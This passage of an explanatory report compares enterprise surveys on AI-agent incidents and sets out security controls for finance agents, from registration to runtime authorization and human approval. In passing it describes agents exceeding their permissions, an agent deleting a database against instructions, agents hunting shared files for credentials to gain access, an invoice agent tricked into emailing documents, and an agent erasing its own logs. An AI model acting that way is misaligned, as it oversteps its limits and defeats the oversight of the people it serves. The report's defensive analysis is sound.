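### One kind of event, two very different answers

Delinea's September survey got the highest figure in the table, even though it asked about only one kind of problem, AI accessing sensitive information beyond its task. A question about one kind of problem should normally produce a lower figure than a question about any problem. Illumio's respondents also worked in IT and security, but only 24% of them said AI had accessed data it should not have reached.

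Differences in wording could explain much of this 63-percentage-point gap. For example, an employee might ask an AI assistant for the date of a meeting, and the assistant might search her whole mailbox, including a letter about a colleague's salary. The task did not require the letter, so the search would fit Delinea's description. But the employee had given the assistant access to the mailbox, so her company might not tell Illumio that the assistant had reached data it should not have.

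Delinea also counted organizations that only suspected such access. Only 34% of organizations in a survey for the technology company Thales knew where all their data was, according to Fortune (2026). Security leaders at the others may be unable to rule out that an AI tool has read something sensitive, and so may easily suspect that one has.

Differences in wording don't fully explain why the counts differ. The security company Proofpoint asked about "suspicious or confirmed" AI-related incidents, which sounds about as broad as Delinea's September question, but CIO Influence reports a figure of only 42%. AI was also common among those respondents, since 87% of the organizations had deployed AI assistants beyond the pilot stage.

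A single survey can also produce several headline figures. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% of respondents had a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and 53% had agents that exceeded their intended permissions. Only 8% said their agents never exceeded them. Ben Kliger, chief executive of Zenity, which sponsored the survey, concluded from the 8% figure that violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations".

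That conclusion goes too far. If 53% had violations and 8% never did, the other 39% may have meant that violations were rare or that they didn't know. The alliance is a nonprofit and did its own analysis, but Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

The alliance's 53% and EMA's 65% are both about agents going beyond their limits, but the two surveys sampled different kinds of organizations. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes a sample restricted to organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. The alliance, which collected its answers in September and November 2025, surveyed people at organizations of various sizes. Larger companies with more agents could account for the whole 12-point difference, so it doesn't necessarily show that the problem grew in the less than a year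 between the surveys.

### What the percentages are percentages of

Kiteworks' 80% is mostly a count of ordinary security incidents. Of its 459 respondents, 74% reported a general security incident. Another question covered AI-specific incidents, which 64% of the organizations that had deployed AI reported. Since 64% of all organizations had deployed it, the share of the full sample with an AI-specific incident is

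0.64 × 0.64 = 41%.

AI-specific incidents added only six percentage points to the total, because most organizations that had one had also had a general incident. Kiteworks gave the 80% figure in its press release without this breakdown, so a reader could easily mistake it for a figure about AI.

The fair comparison for Delinea's 84% is Kiteworks' 64%, which covers only organizations that had deployed AI. Across the full samples, the figures are 74% for Delinea and 41% for Kiteworks. Delinea's figure is much higher either way, even though the two surveys' headlines seemed about equally alarming.

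Some of the remaining gap probably comes from who answered, since finance leaders are more likely than security and compliance staff to notice bookkeeping errors.

A longer period also raises a percentage. The risk consultancy Kroll (2026) found that 76% of organizations had experienced a security incident involving AI applications or models, but in the past two years. If the risk was the same in both years, and an incident in one year made an incident in the other no more likely, the yearly share would be 51%, because

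1 − (1 − 0.51)² = 0.76.

The true yearly share is probably higher than 51%, since the same companies tend to have repeated incidents. It could be as high as 76% if every affected company had an incident in both years.

Kroll also reports that 27% of organizations had AI-related security incidents that cost more than $1 million. That is more than a third of the 76% that had any incident, which seems high given that many other surveys report a lot of near misses. Estimates of losses are usually the least reliable answers in such surveys, so the 27% is more doubtful than the 76%.

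### Who answered, and what they could know

Executives may hear about fewer problems than their employees do. In Okta's survey, 90% of executives were confident they could see which AI tools their organization used, but 52% of the knowledge workers surveyed had used AI tools without approval. An executive who doesn't know about a tool is unlikely to report an issue with it, which may be one reason Okta's figure is the lowest among the security surveys in the table.

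Security staff have gaps in their knowledge too. When Kiteworks asked respondents about their own security infrastructure without letting them consult a colleague, 49% could not identify the system that collects their company's logs. Many of them presumably also answered the question about incidents from memory.

Finance departments seldom keep systematic records of AI failures. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) found that only 29% of organizations track where AI adoption fails. If the same were true of Delinea's AI users, at least 55% of them (84 − 29) would have reported an issue without tracking such failures. Their reports could still be right, because people can remember an error such as a duplicate payment to a supplier even if no system tracks it.

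Workiva's question depends less on respondents' impressions. An AI error counts only if it got past the people who prepared the document, reached the board or someone outside the company, and was then found in an internal audit. The 26% therefore excludes companies that caught their errors in time and companies whose auditors never found them, so the share of companies with AI errors of some kind could be much larger.

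Workiva does not say how serious the errors were. A wrong percentage in a board paper would count the same as a false profit figure in an annual report.

The trade press also changed this finding. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, wrote that internal audits had detected the mistakes "before they reached" external audiences or board members. In that version, the audits worked and the errors did no damage, but Workiva reported the opposite.

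Kroll found AI incidents less often at companies with stronger security. The share with an incident fell from 89% at companies with very low "cyber maturity" to 54% at those with very high maturity. Companies that watch their AI closely should find more incidents, but good security may prevent more than the closer monitoring reveals. If Kroll relied on companies' own ratings, companies may also have rated their security lower after an incident.

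DigiCert's results by industry don't show the same pattern. DigiCert describes telecom and media companies as furthest along in governing AI, and 81% of them reported an incident or vulnerability. Manufacturing had the lowest share, 65%. The share for financial companies was 82%, close to Delinea's figure, but DigiCert asked their IT and security staff about security problems, so the similarity doesn't confirm what the finance leaders in Delinea's survey reported.

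Surveys by different companies can disagree widely even about identity-related breaches, an older and more familiar subject than AI incidents. The security company Sophos found that 71% of organizations had at least one such breach in the previous 12 months, according to Security Management (2026). Palo Alto Networks (2026) found that nine out of ten had a "successful" one. Both companies surveyed thousands of security leaders, so chance explains almost none of the 19-point difference. That difference is nearly as large as the 20-point gap between Delinea's 84% and the 64% Kiteworks found among AI-using organizations.

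### Government surveys and breach studies

The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* used a random sample of businesses, which avoids the biggest weakness of these polls. Of the 2,180 businesses surveyed, 43% had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the share was 74%.

That is the same as the share of Kiteworks' respondents who reported a general security incident. Most of those respondents worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. A high percentage is not by itself a sign of a bad sample, because large organizations have more staff and more systems, and most of them will have had an incident to report if the definition is broad enough.

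The British definition is very broad. It includes phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into revealing a password or sending money, and 85% of the businesses with a breach or attack had received them. Counting only cyber crimes, a stricter category, lowers the share of businesses affected from 43% to 20%.

The government's count would leave out almost everything in Delinea's October survey, because incidents such as an orphaned agent or an AI recording desks as office supplies are not attacks. The forged invoice that deceived the manufacturer's agent might count as attempted fraud, but the headline figure would not show that an AI had approved the payment.

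IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* counts AI cases separately. The Ponemon Institute, a research organization, studied 600 organizations between March 2024 and February 2025, and 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application. Another 8% didn't know whether they had had one. Ponemon chose only organizations that had had a data breach of some kind, so the share among companies in general would be lower than 13%.

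IBM reported that 97% of organizations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI. How strongly this supports Delinea's view of the problem depends on how many of the other organizations also lacked them. If nearly all did, the missing controls would not distinguish the companies that had an AI breach from those that did not. Like Delinea, IBM has an interest in the subject because it sells security products and advice.

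The 13% is the strictest of these figures because it counts only companies that had data exposed or stolen through the AI itself. A company whose AI paid an invoice twice would not be included. The figure is also the oldest, from a time when few companies had agents in their accounting systems.

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses case records from investigators, insurers, police forces and others. It covers 22,052 security incidents, including 12,195 confirmed cases of data reaching someone unauthorized. Someone had looked into each case, while the surveys rely on what respondents remember and choose to report.

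But a case gets into Verizon's data only if a contributing organization hears about it. Finance departments normally correct a wrong entry themselves, with no reason to call in a forensic investigator. Verizon also groups cases mainly by how they happened, with categories such as system intrusion and miscellaneous errors, so its totals don't show what share AI caused.

### Why public databases hold so few cases

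The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, records events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it before adding it. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023.

In an earlier press release, Kiteworks called these 233 cases "AI privacy incidents", but the database covers harm of every kind, including deepfake scams and self-driving car accidents. Few of its cases involve a company's accounts.

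Delinea found about 738 organizations with an issue in a sample of 879, more than three times as many as the database recorded for the whole world in 2024. Both counts can be right, because very few internal problems ever become public. The following example uses invented figures:

| Stage | Assumption | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with AI in their business applications | | 20,000 |
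| Companies with at least one issue in a year | 84% | 16,800 |
| Issues at those companies | Five each | 84,000 |
| Issues that harm someone outside the company | 1 in 100 | 840 |
| Issues that a victim, court or journalist makes public | 1 in 10 | 84 |
| Issues that someone submits and the editors accept | 1 in 2 | 42 |

In this example, one issue in 2,000 reaches the database. If the true share of companies with an issue were 42% instead of 84%, the database would gain 21 cases a year instead of 42. Nobody could tell from the yearly count which share was correct without knowing how often companies' problems become public.

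Companies have little reason to publicize their own mistakes. Public companies in the United States must disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, but a duplicate payment of $6,300 is far too small to qualify. The SaaStr database deletion became widely known because Jason Lemkin described it online while it was happening. A finance chief whose agent had deleted a month of purchase orders would more likely restore the backup without publicizing the loss.

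The two kinds of count also differ when one fault affects many companies. If a popular accounting tool applied the wrong tax code for 500 companies, an editor would probably record one incident, while a survey could count all 500 companies.

Unlike the surveys, the database links its entries to published reports, so a reader can check what happened and who reported it. It is useful for learning how AI fails, but a rise in its yearly total may only mean that journalists have become more interested in AI.

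The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also runs an incident monitor. It uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news coverage, so it doesn't depend on volunteers to submit cases. It would still miss a miscoded invoice, because news outlets wouldn't report one.

### Delinea's earlier surveys

Besides the survey with the 87% figure, Delinea published two others on AI and identity security in the 14 months before the October results. Delinea (2025) surveyed more than 1,700 IT decision-makers for a report released on September 3, 2025. Only 44% of organizations said their security architecture was fully equipped to support secure AI. Delinea's *Uncovering the Hidden Risks of the AI Race* (2026), the March report, describes gaps in how companies find and control the accounts that AI uses. It does not give the share of organizations that had an AI-related incident,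 so it has no earlier figure to compare with the 84%.

The surveys' most similar questions were about "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use without approval. In September 2025, 56% of organizations said they faced shadow AI issues at least once a month. In March 2026, 53% said they regularly encountered unsanctioned AI tools and agents accessing company systems or data.

"Regularly" could mean every week or every quarter, and an unapproved tool might cause an issue without accessing company systems. Even if the wording had been identical and both samples random, chance could explain a difference of about three points between surveys of this size. The two results therefore give no evidence that shadow AI became more or less common.

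Comparing other pairs of figures would produce absurd trends. In September 2025, Delinea reported that 66% of organizations used AI agents. The October 2026 figure was 35%, but it was lower because the earlier survey asked IT leaders about agents anywhere in the organization, while the later one was about agents that can take actions in business applications.

In 2025, 93% of the IT leaders believed their security for machine identities kept pace with emerging threats, but only 11% of the AI users in October 2026 said their controls were keeping pace with AI deployment. Some of that difference might reflect a real loss of confidence as companies adopted more AI. But the IT leaders were judging their own work, while many of the finance leaders in the second survey were judging someone else's.

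## Which controls address these failures

The AI-related issues that Delinea's respondents reported need different remedies, however common they really are. Closing an orphaned agent's account, for example, won't stop another agent from misreading an invoice. The available controls can be ordered roughly by when they apply to an agent, from its setup to its owner's departure from the company.

### Registration and a separate identity

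Registration means that an agent gets no access until a central list records its purpose, the applications it uses and the employee responsible for it. If the company later finds a permission conflict or a payment nobody can explain, it knows whom to ask. It can also find a departing employee's agents before they become orphaned.

Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for what it does, while the security chief should be responsible for its limits and the means to stop it. In accounts payable, the business leader would be the department head rather than the administrator who connected the agent. That makes sense, because the administrator has no way of knowing what a pump repair should cost.

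Filling in the register entry might take half an hour, but approval can take much longer. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews with 154 executives for an Amazon Web Services report. Some of their organizations applied reviews designed for six-month projects to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and the register then mostly lists agents from employees who were willing to wait.

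Employees may also build agents inside ordinary office software without realizing anyone would want to know. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) reports usage data that Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems. Among organizations with at least one agent, the median organization had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms. These counts don't depend on anyone's memory, although Nudge's customers may not be typical.

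Delinea's advice on registration has changed. Its March report has a section headed "Visibility comes first". In an August interview, its chief executive, Art Gilliland, said that trying to discover every agent was "wasting your time" and that companies should guard the systems that matter instead. SiliconANGLE's *Delinea targets AI agent risks with real-time authorization* (2026) covers the interview, which Delinea sponsored. His argument is reasonable for agents that exist for only a few minutes, and a control on the payment system can stop an unregistered agent too. But the finance department can't use that control to find out who should update an agent that posts outdated rebate estimates. Delinea had also announced a product for Gilliland's recommended approach about a week before the interview.

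A finance department could reasonably require registration only for agents that can change records in a critical application, and have the application refuse any that aren't registered.

After registration, the agent needs its own non-human identity, so that the application's log shows which changes the agent made and which an employee made. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, more than two thirds of organizations could not clearly tell agent actions from human ones. According to Help Net Security, an agent that works through its builder's access may also keep that access after the builder changes jobs.

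A separate account also allows the agent to have fewer permissions than its builder. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, lists "identity and privilege abuse" among the ten main risks of AI agents. The security vendor PointGuard AI writes in *OWASP ASI03*, its account of that entry, that true least privilege is impossible for an agent without its own identity.

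The added work is mostly administrative, since every new account needs an owner, a credential and a place in the regular access reviews. The separation can also break down later. Michael Scott, security chief of the data company Immuta, points out in an interview with Zorz (2026), in *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, that an agent may create another agent to handle part of a task. If both use the same account, no one can tell from the log which one made a change.

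### Least privilege and conflicts between applications

Under least privilege, an agent that drafts invoices can read supplier records and create drafts, but it can't release payments or change a supplier's bank details. A convincing email may cause the agent to try, but the application will block the attempt. This restriction prevents some incorrect transactions and limits the damage from others.

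Scott argues that an agent should have less access than the person it works for, because it may find ways to complete a task that nobody anticipated when granting its permissions. A finance manager's invoice agent doesn't need to see everyone's salary, even if the manager can.

It is hard to know in advance which permissions an agent will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Accounts payable is one of the easier cases because the same steps recur every month. Permissions are harder to set for an agent that investigates unexplained differences in the accounts, because the records it needs only become clear once the investigation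 starts.

Strict permissions also create work. If an agent handles 100 invoices a day and lacks a permission it needs for three of them, an employee who spends ten minutes on each of those three loses half an hour a day. After a few weeks, somebody will probably suggest giving the agent the permission. Nandakumara told Zorz that companies intend to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

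Illumio asked its respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least popular answer. Guardrails, the instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, were among the most popular. They cost little and are worth having, but an agent can disobey instructions. Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database even though he had told it not to change anything. The AWS report covered by Markovic recommends setting security limits outside the agent for this reason.

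Least privilege doesn't stop someone from misusing a permission that the agent needs. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that someone tricks into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. The agent may need email to ask suppliers about missing order numbers, so the company can't just remove its email access. The company could let the agent email only addresses in the supplier records, which would stop most outsiders but not an attacker who had broken into a supplier's mailbox.

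For a segregation-of-duties check, the company lists the combinations of permissions that no account may hold, such as creating a supplier and approving a payment. It must then translate each application's permissions into common terms, because one system may call supplier creation "vendor maintenance" and another "business partner edit". Software can then collect everything an account can do across all the applications and compare it with the list. If the manufacturer whose agent paid a forged $48,600 invoice had run this check before granting the second permission in June, it would have found the conflict three months before the invoice arrived.

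Most of the effort goes into the translation, which someone must update whenever an application changes. Small departments also get warnings they can't easily act on, because they have too few people to divide the work.

For agents, the check must also cover which other agents each one can instruct. PointGuard AI describes a pattern in which an agent with few permissions passes valid-looking instructions to a more powerful one. Suppose one agent can register suppliers and another can pay them, and the second acts on messages from the first. Checking each account separately would find nothing wrong, but a single forged invoice could still result in a payment.

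Dividing work between two agents may add little protection even when neither can instruct the other. If each accepts one forged invoice in 20 and their mistakes are independent, only one forgery in 400 gets past both. If both use the same AI model and read the same PDF, a forgery that gets past one will usually get past the other, and the rate stays close to one in 20. The second agent is more useful if it works from different evidence, such as the purchase order and the delivery record.

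### Access that expires

A company can set an expiry on the credential an agent uses for a particular session, or on the agent's underlying right to obtain such credentials. These two limits help with different problems.

Short-lived credentials mainly limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. An agent that works for ten minutes on each of 250 days a year is active for about 42 hours, or 0.5% of the year. If its credential never expires, a thief can also use it during the other 99.5%. Help Net Security cites a 2025 case in which attackers stole the access tokens that companies had granted to an AI chat tool called Drift, then used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems. An application receives such a token when someone clicks "allow", and the token often keeps working long after the employee has stopped using the tool.

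Session expiry does not stop an orphaned agent that runs on a schedule, because the agent gets a new credential each time it starts. The agent's underlying right must expire too, for example every 90 days unless the owner confirms that the agent is still needed. Confirmation takes a few minutes per agent, but an owner with 30 agents may confirm them all without checking whether each is still needed.

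A credential that expires mid-task can also cause errors. If it expires after an agent has sent 60 of 100 payments, and the agent restarts from the top of the list, the company may pay 60 suppliers twice. The credential needs to last long enough for the agent to finish, and the payment system should reject duplicate payments.

Campus Technology reports that 58% of the 2,254 IT and security leaders in Delinea's September survey had a way to make AI access expire automatically when a session ends, though not necessarily for every agent or tool. At 42% of organizations, many agent credentials stayed active until an audit. If audits happen once a year and agents become unnecessary at random times, a leftover credential remains usable for six months on average.

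Companies have long neglected other non-human accounts in the same way. In a 2026 survey by SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, only 8% of organizations replaced more than three quarters of their non-human credentials every 90 days. Sophos found that 34% of organizations regularly audited such accounts or replaced their credentials.

### Checking each action before it takes effect

The controls described so far limit what an agent can do in general. Runtime authorization checks each action individually, including details such as the amount and the recipient. A company might allow a payment only if it goes to an approved supplier, is below $50,000, and uses a bank account that has not changed in the past 30 days. If the agent requests a payment that breaks any of these rules, the system blocks it before the order reaches the bank.

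In the Delinea product that went on sale in July 2026, the agent never holds a password or key. It sends its request to a checkpoint, which checks the request against the company's policy. If the policy allows the action, the checkpoint supplies a credential for that task and withdraws it when the task ends. This combines runtime authorization with expiring access, so an attacker who takes over the agent finds no stored credential to steal.

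Rules that block forbidden transactions could catch a segregation-of-duties conflict when an agent tries to exploit it. For example, a rule could prevent any account from paying a supplier that the same account created.

Access controls can't stop a permitted payment of the wrong amount. If a supplier bills $1,840 and the agent reads $18,400, the supplier is genuine, the bank account is right and the payment is within the limit. Aikido, a security company, includes "argument validation" among OWASP's remedies for the misuse of an agent's tools. This means checking the values an agent sends with a request, and it can reject a negative amount or an impossible date. To find that $18,400 is wrong, the company needs reconciliation, the long-standing accounting practice of comparing a payment with the order, the delivery record or the supplier's own statement.

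Agents can also bypass the checkpoint. Gilliland told SiliconANGLE that an agent may search through shared files, find other credentials and use them to gain more access. The checkpoint can block this only if every route to the system passes through it, so the company has to close the direct routes first.

Delinea's *Securing AI Agents* lists what the company's product covers: databases, remotely administered servers, Kubernetes clusters, cloud consoles, and connections through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI to other software. It doesn't list finance applications. An agent that reaches the accounting system through the protocol could pass through the product's checkpoint, but an agent built into the accounting software, such as Microsoft's, might never do so. Finance leaders who buy the product after seeing the 84% figure could therefore find that it doesn't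 cover the agent they were worried about.

Each check should add too little delay to matter in a payment run. Writing and maintaining the rules is a much bigger burden. If a company makes 20,000 payments a year and the rules wrongly block one in 200, staff have to examine and release 100 legitimate payments a year. The company must also decide in advance whether payments stop or go out unchecked when the checkpoint breaks down.

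In Delinea's September survey, 99.7% of organizations had a policy on AI data access, and about 51% checked access against it in real time. According to Campus Technology, only 19% could detect in real time when an agent accessed data outside its intended scope. So at least 32% of organizations (51 − 19) checked access in real time but couldn't detect out-of-scope access as it happened.

Those answers can be consistent if the policies allow more than the tasks require. A policy might let an agent read every supplier contract when its task requires only one. The check then approves all of the agent's requests, even those unrelated to the task. Some organizations may also have applied the checks to only a few of their AI tools.

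These questions were about access to data, so the results don't show how many finance departments check payments before sending them. Delinea published the results two months after launching a product to close the gap they describe.

### Human approval above a threshold

A company can let an agent make small payments alone and require a person to approve large ones. This is the only control so far that can stop a permitted payment of the wrong amount, provided the person checks the amount against something other than the agent's records.

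The cost of requiring approval for payments depends largely on the threshold. Suppose a company makes 20,000 payments a year, of which 1,000 are above $10,000 and 8,000 are above $1,000. If each approval takes six minutes, a $10,000 threshold requires 100 hours of work a year and a $1,000 threshold requires 800. At $50 an hour, the lower threshold costs an extra $35,000, or $5 for each of the 7,000 additional payments. It saves money only if it prevents an average loss of more than $5 per additional payment. The extra work may also tire approvers and cause them to miss more errors in large payments.

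According to Markovic, the AWS report advises companies to start with human approval and to give an agent more freedom only after it has proved reliable, like "probation for a new hire". This is good advice for errors the company can count, such as misread amounts. It is weaker against fraud, because an agent that has handled 5,000 genuine invoices correctly may never have processed a convincing forgery.

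Thresholds also give people a reason to stay just below them. A fraudster who sends five invoices for $9,900 each collects $49,500 without anyone having to approve a payment. A rule that adds up all payments to a supplier over a month would catch this, but it would also require more approvals for honest suppliers who bill often.

Yubico, which sells physical security keys and has connected them to Delinea's product, argues that an approval step in software does not prove a human was present, because other software can imitate the click. A key that someone has to touch is better evidence of that, but it doesn't show that the person read what they approved.

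### Logs and shutdown

A useful log entry records the action, the agent that took it, the agent's owner and the instruction it was following. An investigator can then trace a changed payment term to an agent and to the email or request that prompted the change, but may still be unable to tell from the entry why the model made it.

Delinea logs a session under the name of the person who started it, and an autonomous agent under its own service account. This establishes who is responsible, but buyers should check that the log of a session started by a person also shows whether the person or the AI took each action. Booth and colleagues also want to track the prompts and data an agent received, and they ask how to make logs tamper-proof. An agent with permission to edit its own log could erase evidence of a mistake while cleaning up after a task.

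Logging barely slows the agent, but somebody has to use the records. At 30 actions per invoice, 20,000 invoices a year produce 600,000 entries, and no one will read them all. The log does not prevent the first wrong payment, but it helps after a complaint or if software searches it for odd patterns.

The last control connects the register to personnel records. When an employee leaves, software looks up the agents registered in her name and suspends them until each has a new owner. This would have stopped the rebate agent in April, before its 3% estimate became wrong. Booth and colleagues list a standard, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, as a possible way to create, update and revoke agent identities across several systems.

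Suspending agents when their owner leaves can disrupt work. For example, suppliers still expect payment the week the head of accounts payable leaves. Naming a deputy owner solves most of this problem. Suspension also misses agents that nobody registered, and it may miss agents whose owner moves to another department instead of leaving the company. Automatically transferring agents to the employee's manager may give them an owner who has never heard of them.

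### One payment through the whole chain

Suppose the manufacturer from the forged-invoice example adopts all nine controls. Its agent may pay up to $50,000 at a time, and any payment above $10,000 needs a person's approval. An established repair company sends a bill for $1,840. The agent misreads a smudge on the scan as an extra zero and submits a payment of $18,400 for approval.

| Control | What happens to the request |
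|---|---|
| Registration | The agent has an entry, and the head of accounts payable is its owner |
| Separate identity | The agent logs in through an account that nobody else uses |
| Least privilege | It may request payments to existing suppliers, which is all it needs here |
| Segregation of duties | The check finds no forbidden combination, because the agent can't create suppliers |
| Expiring access | The agent receives a credential that lasts 15 minutes |
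| Runtime authorization | The supplier is on the approved list and $18,400 is below the $50,000 limit, but the amount is above $10,000, so the system holds the payment for a person |
| Human approval | A treasury employee calls the maintenance department, which has a quote for $1,840, and rejects the payment |
| Log | The entry shows the agent, its owner, the invoice, the amount and the rejection |
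| Shutdown | The agent keeps working until its owner leaves, then stops until it has a new one |

The request met the rules of the first five controls, so they let it through. Runtime authorization sent it to a person only because the amount was above $10,000. The treasury employee prevented an overpayment of $16,560 by asking someone who knew what the repair should cost.

If the agent had read a $184 bill as $1,840, no one would have looked at it before the money left. The company would have overpaid by $1,656 and depended on reconciliation to find the error. The forged $48,600 invoice would have failed much earlier, because the agent could no longer create the supplier it needed to pay. Permissions are therefore the main protection against fraud by an unknown supplier, while catching errors in amounts requires a second source of information.

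### Independent guidance and evidence that the controls work

Delinea's recommendations are close to those of organizations that don't sell security products. For identity and privilege abuse, OWASP recommends short-lived credentials, permissions limited to the task, an authorization check on every action and separate identities for agents, according to Aikido's summary. Delinea's July product offers similar features. This overlap makes it less likely that Delinea invented the need for these controls, but OWASP's list covers security risks, not bookkeeping errors.

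NIST has not yet published final guidance. The February draft by Booth and colleagues proposes a project and suggests three uses for agents: office work, security and software development. None of its examples is from accounting. In a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reported more than 600 formal responses and described the demonstration project as still planned. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use in place of "AI".) NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), updated October 20, 2026, still lists the versions for single agents and groups of agents as proposals.

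There is little evidence that any of these controls lowers incident rates. Teleport's poll on least privilege comes closest to showing this, but it can't establish causation. For runtime authorization, Delinea's launch announcement quotes a product manager at one customer, the communications company Telnyx. He said that recording every action under a named identity gave the company confidence to continue with AI, but he didn't mention any change in the number of incidents.

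In the SANS survey, 85% of organizations used tools to detect identity threats and 55% had an identity-related compromise in the past year, so at least 40% had both. These figures don't show whether the tools helped, because there are no separate compromise rates for organizations with and without the tools.

A finance department can get better evidence at little cost by testing a proposed set of rules on its own payments from last year. It can count how many known errors the rules would have stopped and how many correct payments they would have delayed. If the rules would have caught two of 50 errors and delayed 400 correct payments, the department would probably do better to spend the money on reconciliation.
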